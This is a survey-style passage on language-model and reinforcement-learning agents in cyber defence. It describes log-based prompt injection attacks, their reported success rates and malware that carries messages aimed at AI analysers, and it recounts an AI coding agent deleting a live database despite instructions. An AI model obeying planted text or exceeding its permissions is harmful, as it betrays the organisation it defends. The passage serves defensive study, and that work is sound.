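The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and a real one. A policy may exploit a quirk of the simulator that real machines don't have. If the simulated users are unrealistic, the policy may learn to stop attackers by blocking traffic that real employees need.

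The modelling gap comes from turning network defence into observations, actions and rewards. In some simulators, the agent can see directly that an attacker controls a machine, whereas a real defender has only alerts and logs. Many simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns, but a real intruder doesn't wait while the defender restores a server.

King and colleagues note that older policies take the network as a fixed list of machines, and that changing the order in which the simulator lists them can make the policies no better than random. Adding a machine can require full retraining. KEEP avoids both problems because its graph network applies the same calculation to every machine and its connections, wherever the machine appears in the list.

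Better simulators can narrow the gap. *CybORG++* (2024) presents a debugged version of the CAGE 2 simulator. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a fast, simple simulator against real software running on virtual machines, and making it easy to vary the network and the attackers.

They also describe an attempt by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, to cross the gap. Dstl aimed to train an agent in a simulator called PrimAITE and transfer it to PalisAIDE, a test system made of virtual machines and physical hardware. The attempt had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

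PalisAIDE is still a test system. Potteiger and colleagues write that companies increasingly adopt defenders trained by reinforcement learning, but they name no deployment. Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no production network where a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the responses. Companies do automate responses, but with playbooks, which are fixed lists of actions for particular alerts.

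## Language models that investigate and respond

A language-model agent can look up whatever seems relevant to an alert and choose a response to suit the case, rather than following a fixed playbook. Unlike a defender trained by reinforcement learning, it doesn't need a simulated network to practise in, because it has already learned a good deal about computers and attacks from ordinary text. However, the intruder writes some of the text that the agent reads during an investigation.

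### An investigation, step by step

Suppose an alert reports that an accounts clerk's workstation has connected to a file server for the first time. An automated investigation might run like this:

1. A control program puts the alert into a prompt, together with the agent's instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model requests the clerk's recent log-ins. The control program runs the query and adds the results to the prompt. They include a log-in from an unfamiliar address an hour earlier.
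3. The model requests a list of programs that have run on the workstation, finds an unknown one and reads part of the file.
4. The model searches threat reports for the address and the file.
5. The model writes a verdict with its reasons.
6. The model closes the case as harmless, passes it to an analyst or calls a containment tool, such as one that disables the clerk's account.

Other software has to be able to process the model's verdict, so in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) the model fills in fixed fields for its action, its reasoning, any signs of a threat, and whether the alert seems to contain planted instructions.

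The system in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) starts from a more reliable alert, triggered when somebody opens a decoy storage folder. The agent then looks up the visitor's activity and access rights and writes a report from that evidence. This narrows the investigation, but the visitor still controls part of the log entries. The paper analyses the risk this creates but does not build a defence against it.

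### What the agents find and miss

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on logs from a fictional company set up to demonstrate security products. The logs cover eight simulated intrusions modelled on real ones and fill 57 database tables. In each of the 589 test questions, the agent is given one alert and must follow a chain of records to find a fact connected with another alert.

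A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 for including the last finding before the solution, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

The score includes partial credit, so the best model got at most 61 percent of the questions fully right. It scored 0.825 on an email fraud case but only 0.491 on an intrusion that ran from a phishing link to the takeover of the company's domain. Most of the research team works at Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant for security analysts, so the test isn't fully independent. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher.

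The more recent *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 56 attacks from published reports and uses them to build 370 cases. The cases vary in which logs the company collects and how long it keeps them. Eleven models had to establish what the intruder had done and cite the log records that proved it. On average, they found sufficient evidence for 44.3 percent of the actions that the available logs could reveal, but cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0 percent.

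Presenting the logs better might help language models investigate attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) covers four common investigation tasks and suggests that the models would be more accurate and cost less if combined with existing methods that trace how programs, files and data affect each other.

These scores measure accuracy, not how much time an agent saves. The time saved depends partly on how long an analyst takes to check the agent's report. If an analyst would take 30 minutes to investigate an alert and takes 20 to check the report, the agent saves the analyst only 10 minutes, however fast it works. Checking takes longer when citations are missing.

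### Evidence written by the intruder

When someone fails to log in, the system usually records the user name they tried. A web server records the address a visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's software supplied. Error messages often repeat the input that caused the error. An attacker can choose all of this text without a password or any other access to the network. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single web request can carry both an attack and a message telling the model to ignore the attack.

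A language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, whereas an ordinary program can store a user name as data and never run it as a command. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation by placing commands in the evidence. Developers can mark the evidence as untrusted, and companies can train models to disregard commands inside it, but neither method works every time.

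The injected text can make the model dismiss a real attack, for instance by describing a log-in as part of an approved security test. It can make the model identify a harmless party as the attacker, so that the defence disables the account of an administrator who might have stopped the intruder. It can also make the model call a damaging tool, such as one that installs software or changes access rights. People may notice a disabled account or new software, but they have no reason to reopen a case that the model has closed.

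### A false explanation for an error

The most detailed experiment involves agents that keep IT systems running rather than agents that investigate attacks. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied agents that read telemetry to find the cause of a fault and then propose or carry out a repair. One of their examples uses a test copy of a social network.

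The attacker asks the site to follow a user who doesn't exist. In place of the user name, the attacker enters a short explanation of a supposed fault, saying that the web server is out of date and that an upgrade from a particular source will fix it. The attacker controls that source. The site rejects the request and logs an error message that includes the false user name.

The attacker sends many other faulty requests. More than 100 errors within a minute trigger an alert, which starts the agent. The agent checks measurements of network traffic and memory use, then finds the explanation in the web server's log. It adopts the explanation as its diagnosis and recommends installing the upgrade from the attacker's source.

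The web server had no such fault, since the attacker's requests had caused the errors. The agent therefore blamed a harmless program and chose a damaging repair. It also added the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such true details could make a false diagnosis more convincing to a person who must approve it, although they report no test with human reviewers.

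The researchers ran 180 trials with three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, return to an old version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. About 90 percent of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the agent submitted a solution that matched the attacker's. Another language model judged the matches, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

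The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 84 percent with the more capable GPT-4.1. The lowest rate for any application was 82 percent, on a hotel booking application where the attacker could plant text only in web addresses and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled the text.

Pasquini and colleagues also replaced the false explanation with ten common forms of injected command, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of these trials. The false explanation worked better because it gave the agent an easy way to complete its task.

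They expect the attack to work on security agents too, since these read similar logs, but they did not test that.

### Tests with security logs and cloud logs

Pandey and Bhujang used security logs, but tested a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, without tools. The model classified events, summarised them or recommended a response. The researchers generated artificial logs and added misleading text to 120 malicious entries in each test.

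They tried four kinds of text: plain orders, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's formatting, and orders made to look encoded. A false claim of authority might be a note, apparently from the security team, that someone had already approved the event. An imitation of the formatting might be a fake end to the log, followed by a verdict that the event was harmless.

The table shows the success rate of the most effective kind of text for each task. Success means the model dismissed or played down a real attack.

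| Protection | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average success rate over all four kinds of text fell from 26.6 percent without protection to 11.8 percent with the fixed answers. That average is too favourable to the defence because it includes plain orders and fake encoding, which rarely worked even without protection and which an attacker would therefore avoid.

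A fixed set of answers limits what the model can write, but the model processes the false claim before choosing an answer. This may explain why false authority still worked in a third of the classification tests.

In the summaries, the model usually left out the attack or described it in milder terms. It rarely called an event harmless outright, so software that only looked for a "harmless" label would have missed most of the successful manipulations.

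In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands and asked them to debug cloud systems. He planted 32 texts in logs and error reports and tested each one five times per model. Most of the texts imitated ordinary repair instructions. The test software intercepted the commands before they ran.

The table shows how often the first dangerous command was exactly the one planted. In the last column, the model was prompted to report its findings without making any repairs.

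| Model | Allowed to make repairs | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight models issued commands that would have let the attacker run arbitrary code. GPT-4o resisted one openly hostile text in all five trials but followed another, which cited an invented company procedure, in all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest.

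Recognising the manipulation didn't always prevent dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified planted text in 72 percent of trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19 percent. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. The evidence is less clear for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands in 16 percent of trials with planted text and 18 percent with harmless logs.

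Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of the harmless trials. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that staff had already completed. An agent that repeats the commands from those repairs is a risk even without an attacker.

The two 2026 experiments cover dismissed attacks and damaging commands, but neither measures how often an attacker can make a security agent blame an innocent user. The closest result is the false diagnosis of the web server. Shah's agents also had broader tools than many companies would allow, and he wrote all the planted texts by hand.

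### Malware with a message for the model

Malware found outside the laboratory has also contained text aimed at AI analysis. *In the Wild* (2025), by Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, describes Skynet, a program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained an order for AI models to forget all earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. When Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the order and continued their analysis.

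Skynet seems to have been a prototype. It set up resources it never used and printed stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

A more elaborate sample followed a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links it to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 false system messages about full disks, lack of memory, expired credentials and other failures. Their formatting imitates that of an AI analysis tool, apparently so that a model would mistake them for real warnings and stop its analysis.

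SentinelLABS does not report whether this worked against any model. Antivirus programs on VirusTotal did not detect the sample at the time, but they could have missed it for other reasons.

The change from a blunt order to imitated system messages matches the laboratory results, in which orders mostly failed and imitations often succeeded. SentinelLABS also mentions leaked code from Shai-Hulud, another piece of malware, with a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it. If analysis stops, a defence that sends unfinished cases to a person loses time, while one that treats them as harmless lets the malware through.

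These cases show that attackers have tried to manipulate AI analysts, but not that they have succeeded. The high success rates for planted log entries all come from test systems. Attackers have also targeted other kinds of agent. Shah cites an incident in which someone inserted a prompt into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, ordering the assistant to delete cloud storage and user accounts. That prompt arrived in altered software rather than through a log.

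### Misleading activity without instructions

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* describes decoy activity for reinforcement learning, and the same activity would give a language-model agent something to investigate. Pasquini and colleagues allowed their agents at most 35 actions per case. If an agent used 30 of them on a decoy, it would have only five left for the real intrusion.

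A flood of plausible alerts could have a similar effect. Suppose a company's agents can investigate 100 alerts an hour and an attacker causes 1,000. If the agents pick alerts at random, a genuine alert among them has about a 10 percent chance of being investigated in the first hour. The company could pay for ten times as much computing, but the attacker might be able to send more requests for almost nothing. Grouping related alerts and investigating those from important machines first would help more, as long as the attacker can't influence the ranking.

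Floods can also hide evidence within a single investigation. Pasquini and colleagues note that agents often read only the most recent telemetry. If an agent reads the latest 500 lines of a log and an attacker adds 50 lines a second, any earlier evidence drops out of view within ten seconds. The agent could still find it with a more specific search, but only if it knew what to look for.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and *SecureCAI* (2026) warns that an attacker can send enough text to push out the developer's protective instructions while keeping malicious ones in place. Attackers can also exhaust an agent's computing resources. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that a testing tool called AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws of this kind in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. The test covered agents in general, so its results are weak evidence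 of how a security agent would cope with a flood of alerts.

False narratives can be harder to recognise than floods. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen account to report in a help-desk ticket that the accounts department will move its files that night, then copies thousands of files. An agent that reads the ticket may conclude that the copying was planned. The ticket contains no command for a filter to remove, and a human analyst might believe it too.

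*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a related attack mathematically. The attacker makes small changes to the telemetry that keep it plausible but make the wrong event appear to have caused the problem. The paper deals with reinforcement learning and assumes that at least one source of telemetry remains trustworthy. To expose the false ticket, a language-model agent would also need a trustworthy source, such as a list of planned work that only a few administrators can edit.

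### Filters for planted text

Companies can scan telemetry for planted instructions before the model reads it, but existing filters did poorly in tests. Shah tried products from Microsoft and Google and an open-source classifier, and none detected more than one of his 32 texts. They detected the same texts when he removed the surrounding log format. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors. Two missed all the false explanations, and the third missed 85 percent.

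*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports a much better result for a filter designed for security logs. The filter raised the share of injections detected from 25.0 to 94.5 percent and falsely flagged 0.1 percent of harmless inputs, but its developers tested it on their own collection of attacks. Even at that detection rate, an attacker who sent 20 different injections would have about a 68 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the attempts were independent.

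*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers could defeat most published defences against prompt injection. Most of the 2026 results above come from fixed collections of texts, so they may overstate how well the protections would work against an attacker who kept adjusting the wording.

### Removing free text from the evidence

A defence can withhold all text that outsiders supply from the agent, instead of trying to recognise which text is malicious. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that does this. Before the agent starts work, the tool sends harmless test strings through every input it can find and records where they appear in the telemetry, to identify the fields that outsiders can control. It later replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link several errors to one user.

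Masking stopped every attack when the researchers repeated their experiments. They did not test an attacker who knew about the masking and searched for an input it had missed. The agent solved 18 of 36 ordinary repair trials without masking and 17 with it, so masking seems to do little harm to this kind of work. However, the agent never solved five of the 12 tasks with or without masking, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any harm.

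Masking is harder to use in a security investigation. An IT agent can usually repair a fault without knowing what a visitor typed, whereas a web request may be the main evidence of an attack. If the defence hides the request, the model can't see that it contained commands for the company's database. An ordinary program could inspect the hidden text and pass on only a fixed description, such as "known database attack". But the model would then depend on that program to detect attacks in the hidden text, and the program might miss new ones.

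### Separating the reader from the actor

A defence can also prevent the model that reads the logs from writing commands. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation*, the model picks an action from a closed list. A separate manager then builds the command from a template and checks each part, such as the name of the target machine, before it runs. Text planted in the logs therefore can't trigger an action that isn't on the list.

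In tests with three simulated attacks, the model sometimes named the wrong target or proposed a different action. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* reports that the manager stopped both kinds of mistake before any command ran.

A properly formed request can still be wrong. If planted text causes the model to wrongly identify the payroll server as infected, the request "isolate the payroll server" may pass every format check. The manager would need independent evidence of the infection, or a rule that protects the server.

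Using one model to read and another to choose the action has the same weakness. The acting model might receive only a few fields, such as the machine, the type of attack and the reading model's confidence. The attacker then can't send it a sentence, but can still deceive the reading model into filling in the fields incorrectly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose developers divided its diagnosis into four recorded stages. This let engineers find the stage that had failed, correct it and continue from there, but it doesn't stop the agent from making mistakes.

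### Permissions that the model cannot change

Shah's results show that telling a model not to act may not stop it. Llama still issued planted commands when the prompt told it only to report its findings. It could not have run any of them if its only tools had been for reading logs.

Shah recommends that software outside the model allow reading automatically, require a person's approval for most changes, and block general-purpose commands and any change to access rights. He did not test this scheme. It would limit what planted text could do even when nobody recognised it, but the agent could not contain an attack without human approval.

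Restricting a model's tools doesn't prevent it from dismissing a real attack, because closing a case requires no dangerous command. Pandey and Bhujang propose letting a model recommend doing nothing only if it cites evidence that other software can check. They also want its verdict on serious alerts to be advisory. An analyst would then have to review those alerts, even when the attacker is moving faster than the analyst can read.

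## When the automatic response does the damage, and how its authority is limited

An analyst who checks alarms before acting on them can discard the false ones. If a system acts on every alarm automatically, each false alarm leads to a wrong action, such as disabling an account or isolating a server. Whether the system does more good than harm depends partly on the share of its alarms that are real, which an attacker can lower.

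### How many alarms have to be real

Axelsson worked this out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for an imaginary site with a few dozen computers and one security officer. The site produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records are malicious.

Suppose 20 of about a million records are malicious, and a detector catches 70 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 14 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 1.4 percent of its alarms are real. Catching every malicious record would raise that share only to about 2 percent, so reducing false alarms helps far more.

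| Harmless records flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 12% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 58% |

Axelsson was mainly worried that security officers would stop trusting the alarms. Studies of people who supervise power stations and paper mills suggested that most would do so well before half of the alarms were false, though nobody had yet run such experiments on security staff. Automated response software doesn't react to false alarms in this way, so it would keep acting on all 1,014 alarms.

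That can still be worthwhile if attacks are expensive enough. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong action, *L* the loss that a correct action prevents, and *p* the share of alarms that are real. Acting on every alarm pays if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as a wrong action, the limit is 1/101, or 0.99 percent. The detector's 1.4 percent is just above it. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds false alarms.

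| Day | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Result of acting on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% | Gain of 400*C* |
| 400 false alarms added | 14 | 1,400 | 0.99% | No gain or loss |
| 1,000 false alarms added | 14 | 2,000 | 0.7% | Loss of 600*C* |

The attacker reaches the break-even point by causing one extra false alarm about every three and a half minutes. Above that rate, the owner can either accept the loss or switch off the automatic response. Switching it off stops the wrong actions but leaves the 14 real alarms waiting for a person.

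The calculation assumes that every wrong action does the same damage, which favours the defence, because an attacker can aim false alarms at the machines the company needs most. If each action triggered this way did 10*C* of damage, 40 a day would be enough to reach the break-even point.

Commercial containment is in a much better position if Microsoft's reported precision of 99 percent is right, but that figure doesn't measure how the system behaves when someone deliberately triggers it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. A defender would need that kind of analysis to notice that someone was causing false positives on purpose.

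### False alarms caused on purpose

The simplest way to cause a harmful false alarm is to forge the source of an attack. The sending computer fills in the source address on every internet packet, and some networks forward packets without checking that address. Suppose a company's firewall blocks any address that scans its machines. If an attacker sends scanning packets with a supplier's address, the firewall blocks the supplier.

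This attack works best with traffic that needs no reply. Two computers normally have to exchange several messages before a web page can load. The replies to a forged packet go to the supplier, so the attacker usually can't complete the exchange. A firewall that counts only completed connections is therefore much harder to fool, and the wait is usually well under a second. But it would have missed the Slammer worm, which spread in single packets without setting up a connection.

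Account lockout is just as easy to misuse. Many companies temporarily lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing. If five wrong passwords lock an account for half an hour, an attacker who knows 2,000 user names can keep all of them locked out with about six failed log-ins a second. In 2017 IBM's security researchers reported that Qakbot, a program that steals banking details, had locked many employees out of their companies' networks. Qakbot was guessing passwords to spread, so the lockouts were probably a side effect.

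*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described an attack on systems that write their own blocking rules, such as Polygraph. The attacker sends traffic that looks like a worm but contains text from ordinary requests, for example the address of a popular web page. The system turns that text into a signature, and the filter then blocks everyone who requests the page.

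In a second paper, published in 2007, Chung and Mok showed that attackers can still cause normal traffic to be blocked even if the system tests each new signature against a stored sample of that traffic and discards it if it matches too much. Normal traffic changes, so an attacker can choose text that will become common later, such as a future date in the addresses of a news site. The attacker can also make the system generate many signatures, each of which blocks too little to be discarded. Through analysis and experiments with Polygraph and a similar system, Hamsa, Chung and Mok found that such attacks could block between 10 and 100 percent of requests to the three large websites they studied.

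These attacks all work against fixed rules. An attacker can also poison a learned detector's training data so that it flags a legitimate program. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, calls deliberately triggering false positives an attack on trust, and uses the disputed allegations against Kaspersky as his example. If the owner of a defence stops trusting it, an attacker may not need to defeat it. Axelsson says burglars have long used a similar trick, testing an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to investigate.

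### One faulty update, 8.5 million machines

The largest example of damage from an automatic security action did not involve an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to help its Falcon software, which runs on customers' machines and watches for intrusions, recognise a new kind of malicious behaviour. The update crashed Windows on the machines that received it, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

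Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Some were at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the outage stopped flights and medical appointments, among other things.

CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its own product. The update used 21 input values, but the software on the machines supplied only 20, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. A program meant to check updates before release also had a fault and passed this one. The outage shows how much damage a security product can do when it has deep access to millions of machines and changes them all at about the same time. It isn't evidence of how reliable learned components are, because it involved no manipulation and no wrong prediction by a trained model.

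CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the update file by hand.

### Striking back at the wrong country

Containment affects the defender's own network. An automatic counterattack would affect someone else's, and the defender may be wrong about whose it is.

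In August 2014 *Wired* magazine published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. He described MonsterMind, an NSA programme then in development. He said it would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack automatically, and that it could also counterattack without human involvement. Snowden is the only public source for the counterattack feature, and there is no public evidence that the NSA ever used it.

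Snowden's objection was that attackers can disguise where they are. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. Better checks for forged addresses wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can take over a machine in Russia and send the traffic from there. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also worked through an outside server, so an automatic counterattack would probably have hit that server, not the agents' own systems.

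Under the cost formula, if a wrong counterattack does ten times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the system should be right about both the attack and its origin more than 91 percent of the time. If the wrong target might retaliate with military force, software could hardly ever be certain enough within seconds. The defender can block the traffic without knowing who sent it.

### Learned defences and conflict between states

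Hoffman argues that learned defences could make conflict between states more likely even if no machine ever strikes back. He describes this as a speculative worst case and doesn't estimate its probability. He assumes that machine learning will become good enough for states to rely on and will still have the weaknesses researchers have found so far.

Under those assumptions, a state that wants to get past an enemy's detector needs to know how it works. The state can't simply buy a military system to study, and repeated tests from outside might reveal who is attacking. Its best option may be to break into the developers' training network long before any conflict and copy the model or plant a backdoor in it.

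The defending state has a similar reason to break into the enemy's network. Retraining a model against one disguise often leaves it open to another, so it helps to know which disguises the enemy is preparing, and intrusion is the surest way to find out.

Each side would therefore break into the other's systems earlier and more often, and neither could easily tell espionage from preparation for an attack. In a crisis, a government might discover that somebody had access to its detector months earlier. With no quick way to check whether the detector still worked, it might decide to strike first. An attacker who had prepared a disguise might also feel pressure to use it before the next retraining made it useless.

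Hoffman himself discusses several good objections to this. States have broken into each other's networks for decades, but this has rarely led to a forceful response. Some scholars think that cyber operations have built-in limits that keep them from escalating. Such operations may even relieve tension, since a government under pressure to respond can choose one instead of a military strike. In his answer, Hoffman relies on the political scientists Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who argue that competition between states in cyberspace has steadily intensified over three decades, and that what has held it in check in peacetime may not do so in a crisis.

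The difficulty of defeating an unfamiliar model could also slow retaliation, since a government can't strike back the next day if its attack takes months to prepare. Attackers also usually take the easiest route, as Hoffman acknowledges. A state that can steal an administrator's password may not need to study the detector.

The prediction is also hard to test, because Hoffman expects danger whether or not learned defences become robust. If they do, he expects attackers to have more reason to sabotage them during development, and if they stay fragile, he expects defenders to have more reason to spy on attackers. Progress in making models robust therefore wouldn't settle whether he is right. His practical advice is stronger because it doesn't depend on the forecast. Among other things, he recommends judging a defence by whether it can fail without taking down everything that depends on it.

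### Authority granted in advance

On 1 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as their first joint guidance specifically on AI agents that can make decisions and act on their own.

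The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly. Until security practices mature, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", according to guidance quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. PAI Platform's summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks.

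This advice is hard to reconcile with using a language-model agent to contain attacks. Such an agent reads sensitive logs, and isolating an important server is not a low-risk task. Under a strict reading of the advice, the agent could investigate and recommend actions, but a person or a fixed rule would have to carry them out.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a compromise it calls an action envelope. A named person decides in advance which actions the software may take and within what bounds. Inside the envelope, the software acts at full speed, and people check a sample of its actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and if there is no time to get approval, the software may not take the action. The envelope can combine several kinds of limit, which stop different manipulations and add different amounts of delay.

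### Actions that can be undone

Making an action expire automatically doesn't stop attackers from inducing false alarms, but it reduces the harm each one does. Suppose a wrong block normally lasts eight hours, until someone complains and an analyst removes it. If the block expires after one hour, *C* falls to an eighth and the break-even share falls from 0.99 to about 0.12 percent. On the day with 2,000 false alarms, the system would then have a net benefit equal to the harm from 1,150 eight-hour wrong blocks, instead of a net loss equal to the harm from 600.

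A block that expires after an hour takes effect as fast as a permanent one. The defender may lose some of the benefit, because an intruder can wait an hour and continue. An attacker can also trigger the same false alarm again each time the block expires. An expiry time therefore works best if it gives an analyst just long enough to review the case and extend the block.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* illustrates the value of reversibility with a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, despite instructions not to make any changes at the time. The agent could not undo the deletion, but the company restored the data from a stored copy. The vendor's remedies included separating the agent from live data and making earlier versions easier to restore.

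An action can be reversible in theory but not in practice. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update quickly, but the crashed machines couldn't receive the correction. A company that isolates machines automatically has to test whether it can still release them once they are cut off. Even if it can, releasing a hospital's computer doesn't restore the appointments that patients missed during the isolation.

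### Caps on the number of actions

A rate limit stops a single manipulation or mistake from affecting the whole network at once. For example, the software might be allowed to isolate up to 200 machines a day and have to ask a person before isolating more.

If the system picks alarms at random under such a cap, the loss on the day with 2,000 false alarms falls from 600*C* to about 60*C*. But the share of real alarms among those acted on stays the same, so the cap also reduces the benefit on an ordinary day, from 400*C* to about 80*C*. Dealing with the most serious alarms first would preserve more of the benefit, provided the attacker can't make false alarms look serious.

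A limit on automatic actions causes no delay until the software reaches it. After that, every response has to wait for a person, so an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real attack. A fast worm could also exhaust it without false alarms, by quickly infecting more machines than the software may isolate. One way to address both problems is to set a separate limit for each part of the network and each type of action, so that a flood of alarms about workstations doesn't stop the software from protecting servers.

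Vendors can limit updates in the same way. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the machines first and watched what happened, the file might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. The longer each stage lasts, the longer the remaining machines wait for protection against a new attack.

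### Machines that the software may not touch

Acting on some false alarms does so much harm that no realistic detector is accurate enough to trigger the response automatically. If wrongly isolating a payroll server does as much harm as a correct isolation prevents, more than half of the alarms about that server must be real for automatic isolation to do more good than harm. The owner can put such machines, administrators' accounts and the addresses of important suppliers on a protected list, and require approval before the software acts against them.

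A list of machines that the defence may not block automatically stops an attacker from forging a scan to get a supplier blocked, or from using the defence to lock out the administrators who might have intervened. Machines that aren't on the list remain exposed, but the attacker can no longer pick the most damaging target.

The owner loses the entire speed advantage of automatic response on machines that are exempt from it, and these are often the ones that intruders most want to reach. An intruder may be safer on one of them than on an ordinary workstation. A list of allowed addresses has a similar weakness, because an attacker who breaks into a listed supplier's network can attack from an address that the firewall will never block.

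Narrower blocking, like the kind Microsoft uses for critical machines, limits how far an attack can spread, but the intruder stays on the machine until a person acts.

### Evidence before disruption

Another way to limit the software's authority is to let it take a disruptive step only after it has collected particular kinds of evidence. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) presents C-MADF, a system built around this idea.

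C-MADF first analyses old telemetry to estimate which events cause which others. Heavy outgoing traffic, for instance, should be caused by a program. It then uses this causal model to build a map of the stages of an investigation and the permitted steps between them. The system can't go straight from an alert to isolating a machine, because the map contains no such step.

Two policies trained by reinforcement learning then choose among the permitted steps. One is rewarded mainly for stopping attacks, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack supporting evidence. If their choices differ too much, or the score for evidence quality is too low, the system passes the case to a person.

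C-MADF's developers tested it on CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from internet-connected devices, and compared it with three existing detectors. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 90.5% | 11.2% | 97.9% |
| BiLSTM | 91.5% | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| Weighted XGBoost | 94.1% | 8.4% | 98.5% |
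| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% | 99.7% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% | 90.3% |
| C-MADF without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 21.2% | 96.3% |
| C-MADF without the attack-stopping policy | 97.2% | 25.1% | 95.7% |

C-MADF raised far fewer false alarms than the other detectors without missing more attacks. The causal model seems to matter most, since removing it makes the system flag more than half of the harmless cases.

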